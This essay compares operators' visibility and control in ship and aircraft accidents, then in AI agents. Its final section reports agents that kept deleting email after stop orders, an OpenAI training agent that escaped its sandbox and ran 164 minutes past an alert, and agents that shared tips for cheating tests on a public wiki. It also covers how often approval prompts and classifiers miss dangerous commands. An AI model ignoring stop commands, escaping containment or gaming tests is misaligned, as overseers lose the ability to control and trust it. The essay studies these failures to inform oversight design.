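The third case involves less automation and more people. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait. The destroyer's crew believed they had lost steering, and while they tried to regain it, the ship turned left into the tanker's path. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on its investigation in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019).

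Sailors on the bridge controlled the rudder and engines through touch screens, and could move either function from one console to another. While the crew were moving control of the engines from the helm, where a sailor steers, to the neighbouring console, the lee helm, a sailor unintentionally moved the steering there too. The helmsman turned the wheel, the ship did not respond, and he reported a loss of steering. The collision came about three minutes after that report, according to the engineering news site GlobalSpec.

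The ship could be steered throughout. According to the NTSB's investigation summary, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, the accidental transfer was possible because the system was in "backup manual" mode, which removed a safeguard. The destroyer then turned partly because the port and starboard throttles were set differently, so the engines pushed unevenly, and partly because sailors at the emergency steering station in the stern briefly but significantly turned the rudder to port.

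Whether this was a failure of visibility or of access depends on whose perspective we take. The helmsman lost access when his wheel stopped moving the rudder, but the bridge team as a whole could still steer from the next console. The screens showed which console had control, so the arrangement was technically visible, but nobody took the information in. A helmsman whose wheel has just stopped working has little reason to suspect the console beside him, since a fault in the steering gear would look the same.

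Even a crew that had read the indication would have needed to know how to take back the steering. The ship's written procedures did not describe how to transfer control between consoles, according to NTSB findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. The crew therefore understood neither the fault nor how to respond to it. The control they needed was probably close at hand, because the mode that let one console take the steering unilaterally should also have let the helm take it back.

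A better display alone would have helped more in this case than in the other two. A loud, unmistakable alert at the helm when steering moved to the lee helm might have prevented the emergency, because somebody at the lee helm could then have steered. Showing the uneven throttles as clearly would have dealt with a second cause. The sailors in the stern needed the same information, because without it their attempt to help could push the ship in the wrong direction. They were like the navigator who has a working control but cannot see what the automation is about to do.

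The crew could also have tried to avoid the collision indirectly, by warning other ships by radio. Their emergency procedure required this, but they did not do it. The NTSB found that the tanker's master could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time to manoeuvre.

In August 2019, Navy officials announced that mechanical controls would replace the touch-screen systems on destroyers, Professional Mariner reported. Physical throttles also serve partly as a display, because anyone who looks at a pair of levers can see whether they are level.

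### What accident reports leave out

All three investigations followed accidents, so their reports cannot show how often crews in the same position noticed the problem and dealt with it. Other A300 crews may have tripped the go lever, pressed the right buttons and landed without anyone recording it. According to gCaptain, the *McCain*'s bridge system had operated for years without a major incident because sailors found ways to make do with it. The design may usually have been safe, or its users may have been repeatedly lucky, and one collision is not enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

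Estimating how often a problem occurs requires data on uneventful operations. To find out how often angle-of-attack sensors stick, the BFU obtained airlines' analyses of their routine flight recordings. The airlines had used different methods, which the BFU did not fully know, so when it published its interim report, it still could not say how likely a repeat was.

Hindsight is a subtler problem. Anyone who reads the 13 rows of the Nagoya timeline above knows which ones matter. The pilots experienced the same events amid radio calls, engine noise and their own work, without knowing that the stabiliser would cause the crash. A reader who knows the outcome finds it hard to believe that a turning wheel on the pedestal was easy to miss. If investigators can find an indicator on a drawing of the cockpit or a picture of a screen, it was available to the crew, but this does not establish that they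 could reasonably have been expected to see it.

Accounts of what a crew knew are also partly guesswork. The captain's words at Nagoya are unusually good evidence that he had read the mode, but when he told the first officer to disengage "it", he could have meant either go-around mode or the automatic throttle. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission could not determine which pilot engaged the autopilots, or why. A radio transmission drowned out the conversation just before the first officer disconnected them. The commission recognises only the Japanese version of its report as authentic, so the exact wording of the English translation is not strong evidence.

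Claims about what would have happened with a different display are even weaker. The commission's view that a warning sound would have alerted the crew is plausible but can't be tested for that flight. Crews in simulators have missed signals that designers thought obvious, and an alarm at second 15 would have competed with the captain's order to push. The claim about the modification is safer because it depends mainly on the force on the column and the altitude, and much less on what two people would have thought. Investigators can usually be more confident about how a machine would have behaved than about what its operators would have noticed, so such comparisons favor remedies on the control side, regardless of how well they work.

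The causes investigators name also reflect where they think someone should act. The NTSB gave the probable cause of the *McCain* collision as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and procedures, and listed the steering mode as a contributing factor. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* includes among the causes the decision to move control of the engines while the ship was in a congested waterway. Waiting for open water would have avoided the collision, even with the same screens, steering mode and gap in the procedures.

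## The Boeing 737 MAX and whether showing the automation would have been enough

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart after the same piece of automation repeatedly pushed their noses down. The first crew did not know the automation existed. Before the second crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told airlines about it and explained how to switch it off. Comparing the two flights is therefore a rough test of how much it helps a crew to know what the automation is doing.

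Lion Air flight 610 crashed twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. These figures, from *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* (Daniels, 2020), add up to 346 deaths. In their work on transparency, Skraaning and colleagues give the total as 364, evidently a misprint.

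### How one sensor's reading moved the stabiliser

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The MAX's larger engines did not fit under the wings of the older 737, so Boeing mounted them slightly higher and further forward. This made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply and risk a stall. Boeing also wanted 737 pilots to switch to the MAX with little retraining. It therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that made the control column feel the same and the nose respond the same way as on the older aircraft.

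MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. It relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which in both accidents was the left one and gave a false high reading. MCAS responded by using an electric motor to turn the horizontal stabiliser nose-down for about nine seconds. It stopped if a pilot pressed the electric trim switches, but started again about five seconds after the pilot released them. As on Lufthansa 1829, lowering the nose could not correct a faulty sensor's reading, so the cycle continued.

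The stabiliser's position runs from 0 units, fully nose-down, to 17 units, fully nose-up. On the Ethiopian flight, the first activation moved it from 4.6 units to 2.1, according to the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) by the country's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB). Pilots could oppose this movement in three ways.

| What the pilot uses | What it moves | What happens to MCAS |
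|---|---|---|
| Control column | The elevators | It keeps turning the stabiliser |
| Electric trim switches, under the pilot's thumb | The stabiliser, by motor | It stops, but restarts about five seconds after the pilot lets go |
| Cutout switches, then the hand wheel | The stabiliser, by cable, at 15 turns per unit | It can no longer move the stabiliser |

Pilots naturally pull the column back when automation pushes the nose down, and on the 737 this works better against other automation than it did against MCAS. A switch under the cockpit floor stops the trim motor when a pilot moves the column against the trim, which protects the crew from a runaway autopilot. Boeing designed MCAS to act while the pilot was pulling back, so MCAS disabled that switch. Barshi, Degani and colleagues point out in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that pilots who can't tell which program is moving the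 stabiliser can't predict whether pulling will stop it. The Nagoya crew had a similar problem with an autopilot that they could override with force on the column in some modes but not in others.

Barshi and colleagues suggest that a prominent mode display, an alert or better training could have closed this gap. With any of these, pilots could have known to try something other than the column, but the column still would not have worked.

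The cutout switches stopped MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moved the stabilizer. The pilots' thumb switches used the same motor, so the pilots also lost the quickest way to reverse what MCAS had already done. They could then move the stabilizer only by turning the trim wheel by hand.

### Lion Air 610

As Lion Air 610 lifted its nose for take-off, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on and stayed on. Alerts soon showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. On the 737, each side has its own sensors, computers and displays, and the crew have to work out which side is wrong. The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer had trouble finding it, and there is no evidence that they completed it.

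When the crew raised the flaps, they unknowingly met one of the conditions for MCAS to activate, and it soon pushed the nose down. The captain had the flaps partly extended again, which prevented MCAS from activating while they stayed there, and trimmed the aircraft. But the flaps were then raised again, and the published cockpit transcript does not show why.

The captain then repeatedly countered MCAS with the thumb switches, each time returning the stabiliser to a safe position for climbing. After 21 activations, he handed the controls to the first officer without mentioning how much he had been trimming. MCAS activated again, the first officer used the switches too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

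For several minutes, the captain corrected the automation far enough and quickly enough without knowing what it was, which is the opposite of the librarian's problem. But his control was fragile because it depended on a habit of trimming with his thumb that he could not explain. Barshi and colleagues suggest that he may not even have been fully conscious of it. Had he known about MCAS, he could have told the first officer to keep trimming against it. Better still, he could have used the cutout switches just after one of his corrections, when the stabiliser was in a good position and little was left to correct with the hand wheel.

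### Hidden by design

Skraaning and colleagues interpret the crashes as a failure of seeing-through transparency, in which designers keep automation out of the operator's sight. Boeing had assumed that MCAS was fail-safe and would never need human intervention. Neither the flight manual nor the training for pilots moving to the MAX mentioned MCAS. In emails that a Senate committee later displayed, Boeing asked the regulator to agree to both omissions. Boeing's meeting minutes include a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact".

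The three researchers conclude that displays showing how the automation worked could have helped the pilots "tremendously". In a later journal article, *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, they call the case a "catastrophic failure of automation transparency".

The first crash strongly supports the case for showing pilots what the automation is doing. The Lion Air captain had working controls but lacked an explanation for the aircraft's behaviour. The benefit would still have depended on what Boeing chose to show. Its designers had considered a light that would indicate only that MCAS had failed, and they later merged it with the failure light for a related trim system. On Lion Air 610, MCAS was working as designed on a false reading, so such a light might well have stayed off. A message each time MCAS moved the stabiliser would have been much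 more useful, provided the pilots noticed it amid the other alerts.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive warning that a false reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor could cause repeated nose-down trim. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators, including Ethiopia's, required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions for dealing with this but did not require formal training. Ethiopian Airlines recorded the change to its flight manual in November 2018.

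On flight 302, the left sensor failed just after take-off, and the captain's stick shaker came on. Times in the table start from the first MCAS activation, about 76 seconds later.

| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | MCAS moves the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1, and the captain ends up pulling with about 90 pounds of force |
| 14 | The captain trims nose-up for two seconds, to 2.3 units |
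| 22–37 | MCAS acts again, and the captain reverses it with nine seconds of trim |
| 38 | The crew use the cutout switches, at the first officer's suggestion |
| 43 | MCAS commands nose-down a third time, and the stabiliser does not move |
| 81 | The overspeed warning sounds at 340 knots |
| 107–116 | The first officer tries to trim by hand and reports that it is not working |
| 167 | The captain asks about the earlier caution light, and the pilots identify the "left alpha vane" |
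| 191 | The crew have restored the cutout switches, and make two brief electric trim inputs |
| 201 | MCAS acts a fourth time and moves the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1 |
| 224 | The recording ends |

The first officer named the right switches within 40 seconds of the first activation. He knew enough to choose an action that stopped MCAS, and the third activation shows that it worked. But stopping MCAS did not undo its effect, and the stabiliser was still where the first activation had left it.

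The pilots could have reversed the stabiliser movement beforehand with the thumb switches. The second activation lasted about seven seconds, and the captain took nine to reverse it. At that rate, another 12 seconds or so of trimming would have reversed what remained of the first. But the captain stopped trimming once the ground-proximity warnings ended, which meant that the aircraft was no longer sinking dangerously, but not that the stabiliser was back in position.

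A better display could have made a great difference at that moment, for example by showing that the stabiliser was about 2.5 units too far nose-down, with an instruction to trim before cutting the power. Skraaning and colleagues' argument therefore applies to the second crash too, at least for the first 38 seconds. Announcing only that MCAS was active would have helped less, because the crew were already responding correctly to that part of the problem.

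### Turning the wheel by hand

After the cutout, the difficulty was mainly physical. EAIB's *ET 302 AIB Interim Investigation Report March 9 2020* (2020) describes tests in which people turned the trim wheel on a flight-control test rig. Magnis (2020) copied out the results in a pilots' forum post, *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*. The final row below is the manufacturer's calculation for the accident itself, which Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* quotes from the interim report.

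| Conditions | Force on the wheel | What participants found |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 9 lb | Easy |
| 250 knots, in trim | 15 lb | Possible with one hand |
| 340 knots, in trim | 21 lb | Jerky, and tiring over 15 turns |
| 340 knots, 1.5 units out of trim | 30–40 lb | Impossible with one hand, awkward with two |
| 340 knots, 2.5 units out of trim (calculated) | 42–53 lb | Beyond what the rig could reproduce |

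The rig measurements make the calculated force plausible. At 340 knots, being 1.5 units out of trim added about 14 pounds to the expected force, or roughly 9 pounds per unit. Extending that rate to 2.5 units gives about 44 pounds. The real relationship may not be linear, but the estimate falls within the manufacturer's range.

Correcting 2.5 units would also have taken around 40 turns of the trim wheel, FlightGlobal reports. The first officer would probably have needed both hands to turn it, but the captain needed him on the column as well, because the nose rose when both pilots pulled and dropped when only one did. Pulling on the column, the only other control the crew had left, increased the aerodynamic load on the stabiliser and made the wheel harder to turn.

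The crew could reach the hand wheel, but at that speed they were not strong enough to turn it, so they could not control the stabiliser. They had identified the faulty sensor after a caution light came on. The light concerned the sensor's heating, so it did not explain MCAS, but knowing which part was broken would not have helped them turn the wheel.

Two other actions might have helped the crew. They could have reduced thrust, which would have lowered the speed and therefore the forces. They could also have restored the electric trim, held the thumb switches until the stabiliser was back in position, and cut the power again. They did restore the electric trim, but their trim inputs were very short, and MCAS activated ten seconds later. The investigators did not establish why the crew restored it, and the inputs were too brief to show whether the motor could have moved the stabiliser far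 enough under that load. A display might have suggested either action, but by then the pilots were pulling with an average of 94 pounds of force and had little attention to spare for reading.

### What the investigators disputed

According to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the EAIB named a single probable cause, MCAS's repeated nose-down commands triggered by the false sensor reading. In its final report, quoted by AirInsight, the EAIB called the forces physically unmanageable for both pilots together. All the contributing factors it listed also concern MCAS.

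The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, accepted that MCAS contributed to the crash but objected that the EAIB had neglected the crew's performance. The NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. The BEA's criticisms began with the crew's actions before MCAS activated. It said that when the stick shaker came on, the pilots should have followed the stall procedure, which includes disconnecting the autopilot and the automatic throttle. The captain instead tried three times to engage the autopilot, and the crew left the automatic throttle on.

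Thrust and speed were the most important of these points. The crew left the engines at take-off power throughout, even after the overspeed warning. According to the BEA, the excessive speed and insufficient electric trim together made both the column and the wheel unmanageable.

The rig results support the BEA's view that a lower speed would have made the wheel easier to turn, since it was easier to turn at 250 knots than at 340. However, the rig tests at 250 knots were done in trim, so they do not show that slowing down would have been enough. The interim report also included trials in a training simulator and concluded that the wheel would have been barely movable even at 220 knots. The individual ratings in the forum summary do not clearly match that conclusion, so it is weak evidence of how much a lower speed would have helped.

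The crew's failure to reduce thrust was partly a problem of visibility. False data from the left side had stopped the automatic throttle from changing to its normal climb mode. The EAIB notes that this triggered no explicit alert, and the mode display still showed "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1". The BEA thinks the crew very probably didn't notice that the mode hadn't changed. An unchanged word is even easier to miss than the glideslope symbol that vanished in Sarter and Woods's simulator, so I would not treat the lapse as evidence only about the pilots.

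The BEA also concluded that the pilots probably never saw the messages reporting that the two sides disagreed about airspeed and altitude.

 

The other main dispute was about training. Ethiopian Airlines had sent out the MCAS guidance only through a document system called Logipad, so the airline could not check whether pilots had read and understood it. The BEA wanted this listed as a contributing factor. It also thought the first officer, who had about 300 flight hours, was overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker came on.

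The agencies also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The BEA cites the manufacturer's tests, which pointed to an impact with a foreign object, most likely a bird. The EAIB lists electrical faults in the weeks before the crash and says that a bird strike can't explain them. The cause matters for preventing sensor failures, but MCAS would have responded to the false reading in the same way regardless.

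The BEA (2023) complained that the EAIB had published its report without directly appending the French comments. According to Flightradar24, the NTSB objected that the report had been substantively changed after the NTSB reviewed it.

Much of the dispute about recovery concerns different parts of the same flight. The NTSB's claim is credible for the first 38 seconds after MCAS activated, when the electric trim was working and the speed was still below 340 knots. The EAIB's description of unmanageable forces fits the next two and a half minutes much better. Neither account shows how many ordinary crews would have trimmed fully and reduced thrust in time while the captain's column was shaking and several alerts were going off at once.

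### Sorting the changes

Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months. A board of technical experts reviewed the new MCAS design, along with procedures and training. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* found the design compliant and safe for a return to service, subject to certain actions. EASA, the European regulator, carried out its own extended design review and summarised it in the *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). Four of the main changes would have depended on the crew to different degrees.

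| Change | Type | Probable effect on the two flights |
|---|---|---|
| An alert when the angle-of-attack sensors disagree | Visibility | Gives both crews a better clue to the fault, if they notice it |
| MCAS compares both sensors before acting | Control | Prevents every activation on both flights |
| MCAS acts only once per event | Control | Spares the Lion Air crew the repeated activations and prevents the final one on the Ethiopian flight |
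| The column can always overcome MCAS | Control | Lets either crew hold the nose up by pulling |

The alert would probably have helped the Lion Air crew more than the Ethiopian crew, who seem to have missed two similar messages and who found the cutout switches without it. Software that compared the two angle-of-attack sensors would have worked even if neither crew had noticed anything. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor reached 74.5 degrees while the right one never read more than 15.3.

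Limiting MCAS to one activation would not have been enough by itself. A single activation moved the Ethiopian aircraft's stabiliser by 2.5 units, which is about as far out of trim as it was when the first officer could not turn the trim wheel. The limit would have let the captain trim without MCAS activating again, but he would still have had to trim promptly. Making sure that pilots could overcome MCAS with the control column removes that need.

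Only that last change gives the pilots more control in the strict sense. The other two control changes restrict what MCAS does, so the pilots have less to correct. Skraaning and colleagues speculate that a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had required consistent readings from several sensors. If so, apparency would matter less than they suggest in their account of the crashes.

The case for apparency is strong for Lion Air 610, whose captain had effective controls but no explanation of what the aircraft was doing. For Ethiopian 302, it is strong only up to the point when the crew used the cutout switches. Neither aircraft had a good live display of MCAS, so we can't know from these flights how a crew would have done with one. The guidance given to the Ethiopian pilots was a poor substitute.

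Faulty sensors can agree, as they did on Lufthansa 1829, so comparing two sensors won't catch every fault. If both sensors on a MAX stuck at the same high reading, MCAS would detect no disagreement and could still act, and the new alert would not appear. The pilots would then have to rely on the control column, which should now give them enough control to hold the nose up even if they don't know what is pushing it down.

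## AI agents that people can watch but not readily stop

When pilots pull the column on the redesigned 737 MAX, they act on the aircraft directly, whatever the software is doing, but many commands that people give to AI agents have no such direct effect. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, connected to tools that let it run code, edit files or send email. Its operator is usually the person who gave it the task. Agents describe their work in ordinary language, so an operator can often follow one more easily than a pilot can follow an autopilot, but stopping an agent can be harder than following it.

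Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* explains that an agent consists of a model and software called a harness. The model generates text, some of which requests actions, such as deleting a file. The harness connects the model to files, accounts and tools, and determines which actions the agent can take. An operator can therefore try to stop an agent by changing what the model generates or by preventing the harness from carrying out the requested actions.

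### What the operator sees

Most agent interfaces show a log of actions, such as "opened report.docx" or "deleted 12 files". Many also show some of the model's reasoning, and some send alerts when a monitoring program finds something suspicious. The log is usually the most reliable of these, because it records what the harness did. But an entry often appears only after the action has started or finished.

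Displayed reasoning, often called chain of thought, is text that the model generates before acting. It can give the user a few seconds' warning. If a user asked for a list of old files and the reasoning mentions deleting them, the user can spot the misunderstanding before any files are gone. But because the text is not a record of the computation that produced the action, it may omit something that influenced the action or give a neater explanation than the true one. It also takes time to read, and the harness does not wait for the user unless someone has designed it to.

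OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, describes an alert system for AI agents. The system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has misunderstood its instructions in serious matters, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. The agent keeps working during the review, so an action may be complete before the system identifies a problem. The guide warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

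Whether the system can stop an agent depends on how the developer's software connects to the model. With some types of connection, the system can block the agent from continuing. With others, it can send the developer an alert but does not stop the agent automatically. Developers in the second group can watch the agent but can't stop it unless their own software can. The alert contains little more than an identification number, which the developer's software has to use to look up the details, and those may not include a reason.

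### Typing "stop" and ending the process

The controls that agent interfaces offer act on different parts of the system.

| Control | What it acts on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message | The text the model receives | The model misinterprets it or receives it late |
| Approval prompt | One action, before the harness carries it out | The operator approves without reading |
| Pause or cancel button | The harness's queue of actions | Some actions continue anyway |
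| Permissions | The files, accounts and tools the harness can use | Someone set them too broadly beforehand |
| Ending the process | The running program | The operator reaches it too late, or other copies are running elsewhere |

A typed "stop" is normally a request that the model has to interpret. The model receives it along with the rest of the conversation, including the original task and the results of earlier actions, and then generates more text. That text will probably be an acknowledgement, but it could be another action. Ending the process doesn't depend on interpretation, because the operating system shuts down the harness on that computer, which then can't carry out any more actions. Neither method restores what the agent has already deleted.

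According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using the open-source agent OpenClaw to archive old email in February 2026. She asked it to check another inbox as well and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent began deleting the whole inbox. Yue could see the deletions, but they continued after she typed two differently worded orders to stop. She then ran to the computer and ended the processes there.

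Yue noticed the problem and understood it at once. The failure came at the next stage, when the automation has to yield to the operator's command. Ending the processes worked, but she had to get to the computer first. If an agent deletes five messages a second, an operator who needs 30 seconds to reach the right control loses 150 more messages.

Commenters quoted by Tom's Hardware blamed the way agents handle long conversations. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Yue's large inbox filled this window, so the software compressed the earlier text, and her instruction to wait for approval seems to have been lost. This plausibly explains the first deletions, but it explains the failure of her stop orders less well, because they were recent. The orders may have been stuck behind actions the agent had already started, or the model may have received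 them and continued to generate deletions, but the published account does not show which.

In the earlier equation u = −3x + gr, the automation gave the operator's command r a fixed weight, g. When the command is a chat message, its weight depends on how the model interprets it, so the weight can change from one message to the next. If an operator's last ten messages worked, the operator has some reason to expect the eleventh to work but can't be sure that it will.

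The commenters also told Yue that OpenClaw's software recognises a plain "stop" directly. If so, one exact word typed in the chat box worked as a switch, while the model interpreted everything else. Nothing in the chat box shows users this difference. A separate, labelled stop button would remove the need to remember the right word.

Read-only access to the inbox would have prevented the deletions without any stop command, and the agent could still have suggested what to delete. Yue's instruction to wait was only text in the conversation, so it left the harness able to delete messages. Homeland Security News Wire likewise argues that instructions to stop are of little use if the agent can keep using its tools.

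### When a pause is not a pause

Buttons for pausing or cancelling a run should be more dependable than chat messages, because they act on the harness. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested such controls in six widely used open-source frameworks, the software kits developers use to build harnesses. The documentation implies that the framework will not carry out any action subject to these controls while a run is paused, cancelled or out of time, but none of the six fully kept to this.

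The most common fault affected agents that work on several branches of a task at once. When one branch paused for approval, another could keep running. Suppose one branch asks for approval to close a customer's account while another is about to email the customer that the account is closed. By the time the user refuses, the second branch has already sent the email, so the customer receives a false message even though the user made the right decision. Khan found this fault in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action.

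Khan tested the frameworks without a language model in the loop, so the faults were in the ordinary software around the model, and a model that followed instructions perfectly would not have fixed them. That is encouraging in one respect, because engineers know how to repair such software, and Khan's paper also covers repairs. The tests show that the leak can occur, but not how often it causes harm in practice. They also do not cover commercial products whose makers wrote their own harnesses.

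OpenAI's guide warns developers not to misread "request_paused", a value that an alert can include. If it is true, the monitoring system has registered a block, but this does not confirm that the agent stopped or that anyone reversed its earlier actions. A heating panel has a similar limitation if it displays the command sent to a valve but not the valve's position. The guide tells developers to stop sending further actions themselves, check their own records, and have the responsible person compare what the agent did with the task. It also says that there is no general way to resume a conversation the system has stopped, so despite the word "paused", developers should not count on continuing from where the agent left off.

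### An alert that someone acknowledged

OpenAI also had difficulty stopping an agent on 20 September 2026. The company was training a model in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, but the agent reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI published an incident report five days later. *Durum ciddi*, a Turkish article from DonanımHaber, gives the report's clock times.

| Time | What happened | Minutes since the first outside reply |
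|---|---|---|
| 09:50 | The agent receives a reply from the chatbot | 0 |
| 10:02 | The monitoring system raises an alert at its highest priority | 12 |
| 10:05 | A staff member acknowledges the alert | 15 |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand | 164 |

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) also relays the report and gives the same intervals. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says only that the alert came within 15 minutes, but otherwise agrees. Both add that the run should have stopped automatically but did not.

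Of the run's 164 minutes, 149 came after a person had acknowledged the alert. If the monitoring system had raised the alert instantly, with no other delay changed, the run would still have lasted 152 minutes. If staff had stopped the run five minutes after acknowledging the alert, it would have lasted 20 minutes.

However, a person can acknowledge an alert without understanding it. The reported times fit three possibilities. The person may have thought that the automatic stop had worked, in which case clearer confirmation that the run was still going would help. They may have needed time to work out what the agent was doing, which a better explanation would address. Or they may have lacked permission to end a training run and had to find someone who could, in which case the remedy would be to change who is allowed to stop a run.

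OpenAI's monitoring also had gaps. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the company found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and that the monitoring system had rated some of them less seriously than expected. Better visibility would have helped with those. But on 20 September the alert came early and had the highest priority, and most of the delay came after it. Mediafax reports that the delay led OpenAI to revise its procedures for intervening as well.

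OpenAI had already paused internal access to a model designed for long tasks that summer, after the model failed in ways that its tests had not covered, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Before restoring limited access, OpenAI gave users more visibility and control, added new tests and monitoring, and worked on the model's behaviour. These were sensible changes, but as with Kaber's drone interface, too many were made at once to show what the added control contributed. In response to another incident, OpenAI said it was putting significantly more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning so that it could intervene sooner. More such monitoring could shorten the first 12 minutes of the September timeline, but would do little to shorten the other 152 unless someone or something acted on the alert.

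### One moderator and thousands of edits

Sometimes someone other than the operator sees an agent misbehave. In May 2026, agents run by OpenAI began to post on DSEwiki, a site that German software developers once used to share notes. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective later counted roughly 17,000 posts there. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents used the site as a message board to share tips on cheating in the tests OpenAI had set them.

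Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarises the researchers' timeline. The agents started posting on DSEwiki on 24 May, and a human moderator noticed and began removing the posts on 2 June. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, an average of more than one a minute.

The moderator could see every edit and delete pages, but this control was too weak for the volume of edits. At 30 seconds per edit, handling 1,900 edits a day would take almost 16 hours. The actual work was probably less, since deleting a page may remove many edits at once, but a volunteer on a dormant website is unlikely to have had even a few hours a day. A sorted list of new edits with explanations would have made the moderator faster, but not fast enough to keep up with software that could post all night.

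A setting that made the whole wiki read-only would have blocked the agents' edits however fast the moderator worked. It would also have blocked legitimate editors, but a site with two edits a year could have tolerated that for a while. The moderator had no direct control over the agents, but OpenAI did. The company was therefore in the heating contractor's position and the moderator in the librarian's, although the moderator, unlike the librarian, did not know whom to contact.

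SiliconANGLE reports that visitors from OpenAI's own network addresses first appeared on the site on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. Willison infers that OpenAI shut the agents down, which fits the timing, although there was one more burst of edits on 1 and 2 July. If that inference is right, OpenAI took about a day to stop edits that DSEwiki's moderator had been cleaning up for 20 days. The moderator could see the agents but had no way to stop them. OpenAI could have stopped them much earlier, but for about four weeks it apparently did not notice what they were doing.

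### Prompts that people approve without reading

An approval prompt seems to solve the problem of timing. The agent proposes an action, and the harness waits until the operator accepts or refuses. The operator does not have to act faster than the agent, but does have to answer prompts constantly.

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, relied on such prompts by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them. Most prompts concern harmless commands that users ought to approve, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users would catch a harmful one. To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt was replaced with the text of a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being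 evaluated, but not that the evaluation focused on the prompts.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the decline in vigilance that Bainbridge described. The approval prompt was visible, accessible and able to prevent the action, but most testers failed at the first step, which was to notice the problem.

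Anthropic then gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a separate program called a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, including 800 that people had approved. People had stopped six that it allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have raised the total blocked only slightly, from 937 (89%) to 943 (89.6%).

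People probably do somewhat better in daily work than they did in the experiment, where the testers were not protecting their own files and nothing they approved could do damage. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default for several subscription plans. But the effect is large, and people's behaviour outside the experiment is consistent with it. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks entirely. Those users had given up a working control because they found answering the prompts tiresome.

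Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the sessions.

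The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it let through 11% of dangerous commands. When the classifier misses one, the user gets no prompt and can only interrupt the agent after seeing the action in the log. Auto mode returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. By then, something unusual is happening, so users may read those prompts more carefully than the ones they used to get every few seconds.

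People seem to consider larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that operators do better to focus on a few decisions about direction than on hundreds about single commands. Rejecting a plan also lets the operator redirect the agent before it has done anything, while refusing a command only blocks one step.

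### How often people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) studied how people supervised Claude Code when manual approval was still the default. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

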